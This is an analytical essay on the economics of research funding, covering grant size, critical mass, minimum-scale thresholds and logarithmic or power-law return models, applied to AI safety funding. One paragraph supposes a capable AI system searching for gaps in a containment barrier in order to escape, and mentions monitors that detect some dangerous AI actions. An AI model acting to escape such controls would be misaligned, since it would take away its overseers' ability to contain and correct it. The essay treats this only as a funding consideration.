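As budgets grow, funders must choose between larger grants and more grants. Jeremy Berg, then director of the NIH institute for general medical sciences, compared the money its researchers received in 2006 with the number of papers they published from 2007 to 2010. The correlation was 0.14, and productivity began to fall above roughly $600,000 to $750,000 a year. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found a similar pattern among Canadian researchers. Those with larger grants had less impact per dollar, measured by papers and citations, and researchers whose grants grew did not reliably have more impact afterwards.

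These comparisons favour many small grants, but they cannot fully separate the effect of money from the kind of work it pays for, because some research needs costly equipment or large trials and yields few papers. Sattari and colleagues also found that the gains from extra money came mainly from the largest and best-funded universities, and perhaps from more experienced scientists. They found no clear fall in the average citation rate as laboratories received more money.

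The choice of recipient may matter more than the size of the grant. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) infer that within narrow fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th. They asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties, reasoning that someone who can do more with a dollar should be willing to pay more for it.

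In the study's model, the best reallocation of existing money and time would raise total output by about 160 percent. Reaching the same output with the current pattern of funding would require a total budget about 40 percent larger. Bertolotti and colleagues call these figures plausible upper bounds. The researchers' answers concern hypothetical choices, so they reflect beliefs about productivity rather than later achievements. The model also assumes constant returns for each researcher, so it can't be used to predict whether a very productive scientist would remain so with five times the money. If even a fraction of the estimated gain is real, a funder that grows faster than its ability to judge applicants could see low returns that have little to do with a shortage of good ideas.

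Very large fields also publish more than scientists can read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and new papers become less likely to displace them. Citations measure attention, so useful work may continue in less-cited papers. AI safety is a small field by the standards of this study, but many of its papers compete for readers with the rest of machine learning.

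### Short-run and long-run estimates

The main estimates cover different periods, and none measures the effect of a permanent increase in a field's funding. Azoulay and colleagues come closest to measuring long-run benefits, because they count patents filed many years after a grant, but the funding increase they study was temporary. The long-run elasticities for the American economy and Moore's law come from historical trends and include no comparable test of what extra money caused.

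| Study | What varied | What the study measured | Implied elasticity | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Lucky NIH funding for a research area | Related patents by private firms | 0.44 | Long-run effects of temporary funding |
| Jacob and Lefgren | Winning or missing an NIH research grant | The applicant's papers | Unknown, because losers may find other money (7 percent more papers) | Short run, five years |
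| Tabakovic and Wollmann | University research support after football surprises | Articles | 0.17 to 0.28 | Short run, about two years |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | The same | Patent applications | 1.22 | Short run, about one year |
| Sattari and colleagues | A laboratory's NIH funding | Papers by everyone it employed | About 0.11 | Short run, three years |
| Sequeira and Neves | Research effort, across many studies | New knowledge | About 0.2 | Short run, with existing knowledge held fixed |

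## Does research need a minimum scale before it pays?

The estimates of λ come mostly from established fields, where universities have already built the laboratories and trained the staff. If a field needs a minimum amount of money before it produces anything, those studies could easily miss the threshold, because the fields they cover have already passed it. A funder of a young field has to ask separately whether a threshold exists.

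Thresholds can arise in four ways. Some research has a large fixed cost, such as an instrument or a computing cluster. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) gives the price of the B-Factory, a particle collider, as $293 million, and a collider cannot produce data until it is built. Research may also need a minimum number of collaborators. It may depend on shared concepts that do not exist yet. No budget could have produced an atomic bomb in 1925, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. Or the goal may be worthless until it is complete, as with a tunnel through a mountain.

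Money helps more with fixed costs than with missing concepts. Several groups can share an instrument or rent time on a cluster, so none of them pays the whole cost. A funder can pay more people to look for a missing concept, but can't know when anyone will succeed.

### Critical mass in research groups

University managers often claim that a research group below some "critical mass" cannot do good work. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure this size. In their model, a group's total strength Q is the sum of what its N members would achieve alone and a bonus for each pair of members who work together. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

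Q = a·N + b·N(N − 1)/2

where a is the average strength of an individual and b is the average value of a pair. Strength per member, Q/N, therefore rises in a straight line as the group grows. Beyond some size, people can't keep up with any more colleagues. The group splits into subgroups, and further growth raises strength per member more slowly or not at all.

Kenna and Berche tested the model on Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research of university groups. They measured quality with the government's funding formula, which gave "world-leading" research seven times the weight of work that was recognised internationally. For each discipline they then plotted quality against group size and looked for the breakpoint where the line becomes flatter.

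They define critical mass as half the group size at the breakpoint. The definition comes from asking where one extra researcher would add most to a discipline's total strength. Suppose, using invented figures, that quality per member is 10 + 2N in groups of N people up to a breakpoint of 12, and stays at 34 in larger groups. A new member then adds 24 points to the total strength of a group of 3, 52 points to a group of 10 and 34 points to a group of 20. A newcomer adds less to a group of fewer than about six people, half the breakpoint, than to a group of more than 12.

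| Discipline | Critical mass (researchers) | Breakpoint (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 5 | 11 |
| Applied mathematics | 6 | 13 |
| Biology | 10 | 21 |
| Physics | 13 | 25 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 36 |
| Medical sciences | 20 | 41 |
| Computer science | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 |

Computer science has three entries because three breakpoints fit the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche suggest that the discipline combines several subfields with different ways of working.

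None of these numbers marks a size below which a funder gains nothing by adding a researcher. In the invented example, even the group of three benefits from a new member. The value of each further recruit rises until the twelfth, who adds 56 points, and then drops to 34, so the returns are S-shaped but without a flat stretch at the start. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) reject the idea that good research is impossible below a certain size, and describe the change at critical mass as barely noticeable.

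It is also doubtful that size causes the higher scores. Good groups attract money and staff, so quality may lead to size. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but deny that it is the main cause. They argue that if it were, quality and size would rise together all the way to the maximum score, without a breakpoint. That argument is not conclusive, because a breakpoint could also appear if a university kept hiring in a strong department for reasons unrelated to research, such as student numbers. Universities also decide whom to submit for assessment. Kenna's memoir *Two cultures* (2020) mentions that Coventry University once submitted 9 staff in mathematical sciences, although more than 15 people contributed to the research. The fit also varies widely by field. Group size accounts for 74 percent of the variation in quality in applied mathematics but only 28 percent in medical sciences,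 and Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern.

A study of the careers of 26,876 Brazilian researchers lends some support to the reverse explanation. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) found that the data fit better with productive scientists attracting coauthors than with coauthors making scientists productive. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence about cause, because career totals don't show whether the productivity or the coauthors came first.

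The Nazi government's dismissal of many scientists from German universities in 1933 provides a better test, because some departments suddenly lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to the research of those who stayed. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no evidence that the remaining physicists, chemists and mathematicians became less productive, even when they had lost outstanding colleagues. If pairs of local colleagues were the main source of research quality, their work should have suffered. But these were established departments, so the result can't rule out a minimum size for starting a new one.

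Individual laboratories show no minimum scale either. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) found that, among 398 life science laboratories in Britain, those twice the size published about 48 percent more papers. The data fit a rule in which the head accounts for about ten papers over five years and each other member adds about two, so the smallest laboratories publish the most per person. But the sample includes only heads who had been at the same university for five years, so it would miss any laboratory that was too small to survive.

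Size seems to help whole institutions more than individual laboratories. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 60 studies. Among those of universities and research institutes, findings that larger institutions produce more for their cost outnumbered findings that they produce less. The evidence on laboratories was mixed. Shared fixed costs could explain the difference, since a small laboratory in a large institute can use an expensive scanner or a legal department that it could not afford alone.

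### Large projects with a single goal

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a clear example of a project that is worthless until complete. It had cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and if the government had stopped paying a year earlier, it would have had no weapon.

About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). The basic physics was already known around the world. German scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to industrial production. The spending therefore crossed an industrial threshold rather than a scientific one, and the same money would have bought far less 20 years earlier, before a scientific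 advance had made success possible.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to say what minimum the Manhattan Project needed to spend to build a bomb. Hanford, which produced the plutonium, cost $390 million. Adding Los Alamos, raw materials and general research brings the total to about $640 million, so a plutonium bomb alone might have cost roughly a third of what the project spent. But nobody knew in 1942 which route to a bomb would work, so the government paid for several at once. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the original estimate at about $148 million and the final cost at $2.2 billion, 15 times as much. A budget set at the original estimate would have run out before the factories were finished.

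The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion, had a different kind of goal, because partial results were useful. Its laboratories published stretches of human DNA as they read them, so a scientist looking for one gene could use the relevant stretch years before the rest was finished. The project also built on a practical method of reading DNA that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Its large budget paid for speed and completeness, and much less of the benefit depended on spending all of it.

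People remember the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings because they succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to what large budgets usually achieve. The Congressional Research Service compares them with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. Between 1975 and 1980, energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo did on average, yet observers generally consider it less successful. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it depended on private companies wanting the results. AI safety research is closer to energy research in its dependence on companies, because its results reduce risk only if AI companies adopt them. Three programmes are too few to estimate how often such efforts succeed, but they show that a budget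 as large as Apollo's does not guarantee success.

### Adding up many thresholds

A field can have smooth returns even if every project in it has a sharp threshold. Suppose a field consists of 20 independent, equally valuable projects, each of which achieves nothing until it is fully funded. The cheapest costs $1 million, each of the others costs 44 percent more than the one before, and the most expensive costs $1 billion. Together they cost $3.3 billion.

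| Total spending | Projects finished, cheapest first | Projects finished, money split equally |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4 | 0 |
| $20 million | 6 | 1 |
| $40 million | 8 | 2 |
| $80 million | 9 | 4 |
| $160 million | 11 | 6 |
| $320 million | 13 | 8 |
| $640 million | 15 | 10 |
| $1,280 million | 17 | 12 |
| $2,560 million | 19 | 14 |

If funders pay for the cheapest projects first, each doubling of total spending finishes about two more projects, so the field has nearly logarithmic returns even though no single project does. If they instead give every project a twentieth of the money, the first $20 million finishes at most one project, so dividing the money evenly creates an avoidable threshold.

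The logarithmic shape comes from the assumed spread of costs. If the same total were split evenly among the 20 projects, at $164 million each, returns would be linear apart from small steps. Half the money would then finish 10 projects, compared with 18 with the costs in the table.

The projects also have to be independent. If the risk of catastrophe falls only when all 20 are finished, the whole field has one threshold, at $3.3 billion, and a funder who stops at $2.5 billion has finished 19 projects without reducing the risk. The real situation could be anywhere between these extremes, with some projects useful alone and others only in combination.

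Even when projects are independent and returns for the field are smooth, a donor deciding on one grant still faces the problem of minimum scale. The last project in the example costs $1 billion and adds a twentieth of the total benefit, but a donor who gives $900 million toward it achieves nothing unless someone else pays the rest. The calculation also assumes that funders know each project's cost in advance, and the planners of the Manhattan Project did not know theirs.

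### Which AI safety work has a minimum scale?

Much AI safety research needs little more than a researcher's salary. One person can work out a mathematical argument about when an AI system would accept correction, write tests for models that companies offer to the public, or study the inner workings of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Small experiments on open-weight models need some computing power, but researchers can rent it by the hour.

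Other work has a high fixed cost. Testing whether a safer training method still works on frontier models, the most capable ones, requires training a model of that size with it. An outside group would have to pay for the whole training run, while an AI company already training such a model pays only the extra cost of the safety experiment. The minimum spending needed to answer the same question can therefore be very high for an outside group and low for the company.

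Access to frontier models is a different kind of barrier, because money alone does not remove it. An outside researcher can't test an unreleased model or examine the internal workings of a closed one without the developer's permission. A foundation could double its grants for such work and get no more research until the developer grants access or a law requires it. Spending a small sum on negotiating access might therefore achieve more than paying many more salaries.

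There is less reason to think that AI safety groups need a critical number of members. Kenna and Berche's estimates for computer science, the closest field to AI safety that they cover, range from 6 to 25 people, which is too wide to help much in deciding on a grant. The estimates are also of the group size at which an extra person adds most, so they are no reason to reject a good application from a group of two.

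Some protections are useful before they are finished, but others may not be. A monitor that detects half of an AI system's dangerous actions prevents some harm, and each improvement prevents more. If safety depends mainly on monitors and other partial protections, the first dollars should reduce risk. A barrier meant to keep a very capable system from escaping may have to be nearly complete, because the system could search for any remaining gap. If safety depends on such a barrier, most of the benefit comes when it is nearly complete, and the early spending will look wasted until then.

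## Why do so many models assume logarithmic returns?

A funder who can't measure a field's returns curve has to assume one, usually a logarithmic one. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Under this law, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, knowledge grows with the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information produces only linear growth in knowledge. If the total volume of research doubles every 15 years, each 15-year period brings the same amount of progress. If annual research effort stops growing, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total, so progress slows. Rescher expected this to happen once economic limits ended the growth of science.

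Rescher's law describes a pattern in the history of science. Most AI safety funders rely on an argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who derived logarithmic returns in two ways, one for a single problem and one for a whole field.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

The single-problem derivation appeared in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Suppose spending on a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches the problem's difficulty, D, and then solves it completely. The true returns curve is then a single step. But a funder who doesn't know D can only estimate the chance that a given budget is enough, and that chance rises smoothly with the budget.

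Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems such as fusion power or writing down a precise description of human values, where nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. A simple distribution of this kind is the log-uniform, in which D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

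P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the slope of this curve, the marginal chance of success, is

1 / (z · ln(y/x))

Every doubling of spending buys the same chance of success, and the marginal chance falls in proportion to 1/z.

For example, let x be $10 million and y be $100 billion (both figures are invented). Going from x to y takes four tenfold increases in spending, so each one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5 points.

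If the money runs out before the problem is solved, the funder learns that D is greater than z. The probability previously assigned to lower values moves to the higher ones, and the marginal chance becomes 1/(z · ln(y/z)).

| Spent so far | Chance that this is enough | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, judged at the start | The same chance, judged after failure so far | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, after failure so far |
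|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 25% | 0.11% | 0.14% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.011% | 0.022% | 15% |
| $10 billion | 75% | 0.0011% | 0.0043% | 30% |

After $10 billion without success, the next $1 million is four times as likely to bring success as that same $1 million seemed at the start, because only one power of ten remains before the upper limit of $100 billion. Beyond about $37 billion, the marginal chance of success begins to rise, but this is an artefact of the fixed limit, which makes success certain by $100 billion.

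A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, and it follows from assuming that we know nothing about the scale of the difficulty except that the money spent so far was not enough. If spending z has not solved the problem, the marginal chance of success is α/z, where a smaller α means a harder problem. If α is 0.2, the next doubling has a 13 percent chance of success whether the funder has already spent $100 million or $10 billion. Judged before any money is spent, though, Pareto returns diminish faster than logarithmic ones. With the same α and a minimum difficulty of $10 million, four successive tenfold increases in spending from that minimum add 37, 23, 15 and 9 percentage points to the chance of success.

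Updating after failure also assumes that the funder would recognise success. In AI safety this is doubtful, because a method may seem to work until someone tries it on a much more capable system.

The width of the range assumed for D matters as much as the shape of the curve. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay from 2024, argues that the less certain we are about D, the less likely our own contribution is to be decisive. If we knew that D was $1.5 billion, raising total spending from $1 billion to $2 billion would certainly solve the problem. If D is log-uniform between $500 million and $5 billion, the same increase has a 30 percent chance of solving it, and with the original range the chance is 7.5 percent. A single estimate can also make the extra billion look worthless, as it would if we believed that D was exactly $50 billion.

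### A field of many problems

In the single-problem model, returns are logarithmic only in expectation. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that a field with many separate problems can have returns that are actually logarithmic, so that the curve would be visible in the field's history. The argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that the benefit of solving a problem doesn't depend much on its difficulty, and that no single problem is worth far more than the rest.

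Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. About as many problems have difficulties between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, so both groups provide the same total benefit, but the harder group costs ten times as much. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore produces the same gain. The 20 projects with rising costs in the discussion of thresholds follow this pattern.

If researchers also know the benefits, they can do better by starting with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. These ratios also span several powers of ten, so the same reasoning applies, though perhaps over a different range of spending. If researchers know neither the difficulty nor the benefits, they may divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. Real fields fall between full knowledge and none, so Cotton-Barratt treats these two cases as limits.

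The essay's main example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of effort and each later one takes 5 percent more than the one before, so the last takes 125 units and all 100 take about 2,610. (The essay gives 2,484, which leaves out the last problem.) Because the problems are equally valuable, the best order is easiest first.

| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
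|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 21 |
| 500 | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

If researchers tackle the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort solves another 13 or 14 problems, which is very close to logarithmic. If they work on the problems in parallel, successive doublings solve 17, 20 and 23 more. In the parallel case, the marginal return falls by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, whereas it would halve if returns were logarithmic.

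The difference arises because solving a problem frees effort for the rest. With 200 problems instead of 100, the marginal return over the same range falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic figure. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect is common in practice, since work in a field usually raises new questions faster than it answers old ones. The classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, may be an exception.

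### Logarithm or power law?

*Areas of endeavour* assumes that difficulty is spread evenly over powers of ten. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* shows that this is a special case. Suppose a funder pays for every opportunity above some minimum benefit per dollar. If halving that minimum doubles the amount the funder can spend, returns are logarithmic. If it quadruples the amount, returns grow with the square root of spending. The power-law curve that Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell implies that halving the minimum lets the funder spend more than six times as much.

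The choice between the two curves therefore depends on how quickly mediocre opportunities accumulate. In a reply to that post, Cotton-Barratt still prefers the log-uniform model for the difficulty of important research breakthroughs, but accepts that a power law may suit funding opportunities. There could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially once a funder advertises that it is willing to pay.

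Real-world evidence does not settle whether returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. To produce this fall, total spending would have to rise a hundredfold on a logarithmic curve and 10,000-fold on a square-root curve. The square-root curve therefore fits badly if approvals per year were about the same at both dates.

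A flatter power law is harder to rule out. Bloom and colleagues' figures show that research effort on drugs rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014 while productivity fell 5-fold, which implies that annual approvals rose by a factor of about 1.8. If effort grew steadily, a power law with an exponent of 0.27 would produce that rise, whereas logarithmic returns would have kept approvals flat. But productivity was down 11-fold in 2007, so data ending that year would probably have favoured the logarithm. Scannell adds that the recent recovery in approvals came with fewer eligible patients per drug, partly because companies now work more on rare diseases. A count of patients helped might therefore show less of a recovery.

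The shape of an experience curve depends even more on the unit. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the percentage is 20, a $100 product falls to $80, then $64, then about $51. Cost follows a power law, and the returns are logarithmic only if we measure progress in percentage reductions. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reports that soybean yields rose by a steady 1 percent or so a year as research effort grew. Those returns are also logarithmic in percentage terms, but they follow a power law in tonnes per hectare.

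Most of these records also cover too small a range to distinguish the curves. For example, if a power law with an exponent of 0.2 and a logarithmic curve give the same totals at the start and end of a tenfold rise in spending, they differ by less than 3 percent throughout that range. After a further hundredfold rise, the power law gives a total about 45 percent higher. A funder planning a large expansion could therefore choose a curve that fits past data well and still seriously misjudge future returns.

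*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) made a more direct comparison using publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Rescher's principle held except in the early phases of both disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. A young field may therefore gain more from growth than the logarithmic default implies. But the number of first-rate contributors per unit of workforce growth fluctuated strongly, and counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms showed constant or increasing returns.

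Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, notes that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their own numbers grow exponentially, and takes this as further support for logarithmic returns. Strictly, this pattern fits the Pareto model better, because the chance that the next doubling of effort solves a conjecture stays the same after each failure instead of rising towards certainty.

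### Where the assumptions fail

Funders often know something about a problem's difficulty, which can change the curve. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with routine work costing 1,000 units. Spending less than 1,000 cannot succeed, and the chance of success may rise sharply just above that figure. Or, if a slow method is sure to work for 100,000 units, returns may be roughly logarithmic while researchers look for a shortcut, then jump at 100,000. One reply to Kwa gives the example of COVID vaccines, where doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of producing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

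Logarithmic returns also cannot hold from the first dollar. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the first money spent would have infinite value, whereas in a real field it may have almost none. Another reply to Kwa describes a failed attempt to recommend grants for adapting to extreme heat. The writer couldn't find any organisations working on the problem. At high levels of spending, a field with a finite list of problems eventually runs out of them, and doubling the spending again achieves nothing.

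If one problem is worth far more than all the others, the field's true returns curve jumps when researchers solve it. Cotton-Barratt suggests using the single-problem model in that case, or a mixture of the two models. AI safety could well be such a field. Researchers might make steady progress on monitoring and testing while a single unsolved problem, such as how to give a very capable system the goals its developers intend, accounts for most of the risk. The number of solved problems would then be a poor measure of how much safer people are.

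A correlation between difficulty and benefit changes the shape more gradually. If problems ten times as hard are worth twice as much, each tenfold increase in spending buys about twice the gain of the one before, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.3. If they are worth half as much, each tenfold increase buys half the gain of the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the simplest breakthroughs are sometimes the most valuable, so logarithmic returns lie between two realistic possibilities.

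Some problems may also be impossible to solve. Cotton-Barratt recommends multiplying the value of the work by the current probability that a solution exists. With the $10 million to $100 billion range and a 50 percent prior chance that the problem is solvable, that probability falls to 33 percent after $1 billion is spent without success and to 20 percent after $10 billion. The next doubling of spending then has a 5 percent chance of success at $1 billion and a 6 percent chance at $10 billion, compared with 15 and 30 percent for a problem known to be solvable. The chance of success barely changes in this example because continued failure means that a solution is probably closer if one exists, but also that one is less likely to exist, and these two effects almost cancel out.

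### How much can tractability vary?

Many people in effective charity compare causes by multiplying three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is the share of a problem that doubling the resources is expected to solve, and neglectedness is higher when less money has already gone to the problem. According to the forum's page on the *ITN framework*, this method suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic returns. If returns are logarithmic, tractability stays the same as a field grows, so a funder doesn't need to know how far along the curve the field is.

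Kwa uses the same assumption to argue that tractability varies much less between problems than importance does. If one doubling of resources has a 10 percent chance of solving a baseline problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, Kwa argues, humanity would have much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare among those that are important and neglected. The tractability of most problems should therefore fall within a hundredfold range.

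The log-uniform model supports this argument. The $10 million to $100 billion range gives 7.5 percent per doubling, close to Kwa's baseline. Uncertainty alone would bring that figure down to 1 percent only if the range of possible difficulties covered 100 doublings, or 30 powers of ten. A very low estimate of tractability therefore usually requires a specific reason for pessimism.

Kwa lists several reasons a problem might fall outside the hundredfold range. The problem may be impossible, the next doubling may fall on an unusually flat part of the curve, or nobody may have a plan of attack, as with teleportation. People disagree about whether AI safety has a plan of attack. One reply quotes a view attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, that no approach to the core problem looks promising. Anyone who agrees has a reason to place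 AI safety outside the range.

The result also depends on how people define a problem. Suppose a researcher will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, after 20 years of work. One critic of Kwa points out that the researcher does the same work today whether we call the problem "alignment" or "the part that will be finished by tomorrow", but the problem's tractability is enormously higher under the narrower definition. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 essay on such rough calculations, warns of "illusions of tractability" when problems are broad or speculative. People may overestimate how much of such a problem anyone can realistically solve.

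### Very easy or almost impossible

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) examines a more specific reason for pessimism. A funder who gives a good outcome a 50 percent chance may think it could go either way, or may think it is either nearly guaranteed or nearly impossible, without knowing which. Extra effort should matter less in the second case, just as lobbying a city council matters less if its members will follow a mayor who has already decided.

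In Forethought's model, a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. Its effect on the probability p is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and close to zero at either extreme. If p is uncertain, the expected effect is proportional to

p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average of the possible values of p and Var(p) is their variance. If p is certainly 50 percent, this comes to 0.25. If p is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent, the average is the same but the result is about 0.01, so effort achieves 96 percent less.

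Forethought's own estimates are less extreme. Its essay is mainly about flourishing, defined as achieving a mostly great future if humanity survives. Forethought estimates that uncertainty about p reduces the expected effect of effort on flourishing by about 60 percent. It guesses that the reduction is smaller for survival, which is closer to what AI safety funders care about, because events such as nuclear near misses give some evidence that survival is not guaranteed. The size of these reductions depends on subjective distributions. The formula fails if effort shifts the log-odds by more when the problem is easy than when it is hard.

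If there is a 45 percent chance that AI safety needs less than $10 million, a 45 percent chance that it needs more than $100 billion, and a 10 percent chance that the required spending lies in between, spread log-uniformly, then returns between those two figures are still logarithmic. But each doubling of spending adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of success, instead of the 7.5 it would add if the required spending were certain to lie in that range.

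## Which formulas can link research to lower risk?

The probability of catastrophe can't fall below zero or rise above 100 percent, however many problems a field solves. A formula for risk has to respect both limits at every level of spending, including zero. Some popular formulas don't, although they may still be good approximations over a limited range. Below, R is the probability of catastrophe, x is total spending on safety research, and R₁ and x₁ are today's values.

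### Logarithms and power laws

If every doubling of spending lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points, then

R = R₁ − c · ln(x/x₁)

and the marginal return is c/x. Cotton-Barratt's field of many problems would produce this curve if each unsolved problem added the same amount to the risk. The formula breaks at both ends. Risk reaches zero when spending is e^(R₁/c) times today's, becomes negative beyond that, and exceeds 100 percent when spending is close enough to zero.

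On a power law, every doubling removes the same fraction of the risk that remains:

R = R₁ · (x/x₁)^(−b)

The marginal return is b·R/x, which falls faster than the logarithm's because R also falls as x rises. A single problem whose difficulty follows a Pareto distribution would produce this curve if leaving it unsolved meant catastrophe. The chance that the problem is still unsolved is proportional to x^(−α), so b equals the Pareto exponent α. Risk never reaches zero on this curve, but it exceeds 100 percent near zero spending. Adding a constant to x fixes this.

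Economists who model growth and extinction risk also use power laws, though not of research spending. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assumes that

hazard = d · C^ε · G^(−β)

where d is a constant, C is total consumption and G is the output of safety goods, from pollution control to laboratory containment. In the paper's simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. Doubling safety output then cuts the hazard by 19 percent, but if consumption doubles as well, the hazard rises by 7 percent. Keeping the hazard steady while consumption doubles takes 2.5 times as much safety output. These exponents are illustrative, since Aschenbrenner looked for good data on safety spending and found none. Nor can a funder apply β directly to dollars, because in this model safety output depends on safety ideas, which have their own crowding and stock exponents.

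Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a later paper with the same title, makes the hazard proportional to k^β, where k is the share of potential consumption that society keeps instead of giving up for safety. If society gives up a share s, then k is 1 − s. When s is small, the power law (1 − s)^β is very close to e^(−βs), which is exponential in the share spent on safety.

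In the appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calibrate β using Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's estimate that $400 billion, well spent over a decade, would lower the probability of existential catastrophe from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Spending 0.064 percent of the world's consumption would thus cut the risk by at least 5.4 percent of its initial level, so β must be at least 87. Taken literally, the formula implies that giving up 1 percent of consumption would remove 58 percent of the hazard, and giving up 5 percent would remove almost 99 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their calculation gives no reason to think that β is constant. It does imply that returns diminish at some point, because at the initial rate, giving up 1.2 percent of consumption would eliminate the hazard and any further spending would be useless.

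### The saturating exponential

Jones uses a formula that respects both limits at every level of spending:

R = R₀ · [(1 − m) + m · e^(−ax)]

*R*₀ is the risk with no spending and *m* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, so the risk floor is (1 − *m*)·*R*₀. The marginal return equals *a* multiplied by the gap between the current risk and the floor.

A search for hidden flaws would produce this curve if each dollar had the same small chance of finding any given flaw. Proofreading works roughly this way, since once half of the errors are gone, an hour of reading finds half as many as it did at the start. The floor might come from a developer who ignores all research results. Nobody knows how high the floor is, and Jones's simulations let m take any value from 0 to 1.

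The exponential's weak point is its assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. Testers might find a crude failure in an afternoon, while a model that misbehaves only in very rare circumstances could escape them for years. The easy flaws then disappear first, so returns fall quickly at the start but continue for much longer. If the ease of finding flaws follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities that vary widely, averaging over all the flaws turns the exponential into a power law, (1 + x/x₀)^(−b), where x₀ is a constant. This version also gives a finite risk at zero spending. The choice between an exponential and a power law therefore depends partly on how much the remaining flaws vary in how hard they are to find.

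### Knowledge that scales the hazard

In Gan's model, safety knowledge multiplies the hazard at every later moment:

hazard = (hazard without safety research) · e^(−K)

K measures knowledge by its effect on the hazard, so adding 0.69 to K halves it. The formula makes sense if each new protection stops a fixed fraction of the dangerous incidents that get past all the others. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same formula, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to K and multiplies the later hazard by 0.36.

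The figure of 0.36 rests on judgment, not experiments. Gan's model adds knowledge at the same rate each month, a rate Gan chose to match a judgment that a 12-month pause in AI development would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also assumes in the baseline that knowledge never becomes outdated and works equally well on more capable systems. If new systems make old methods useless, K can fall even while research continues.

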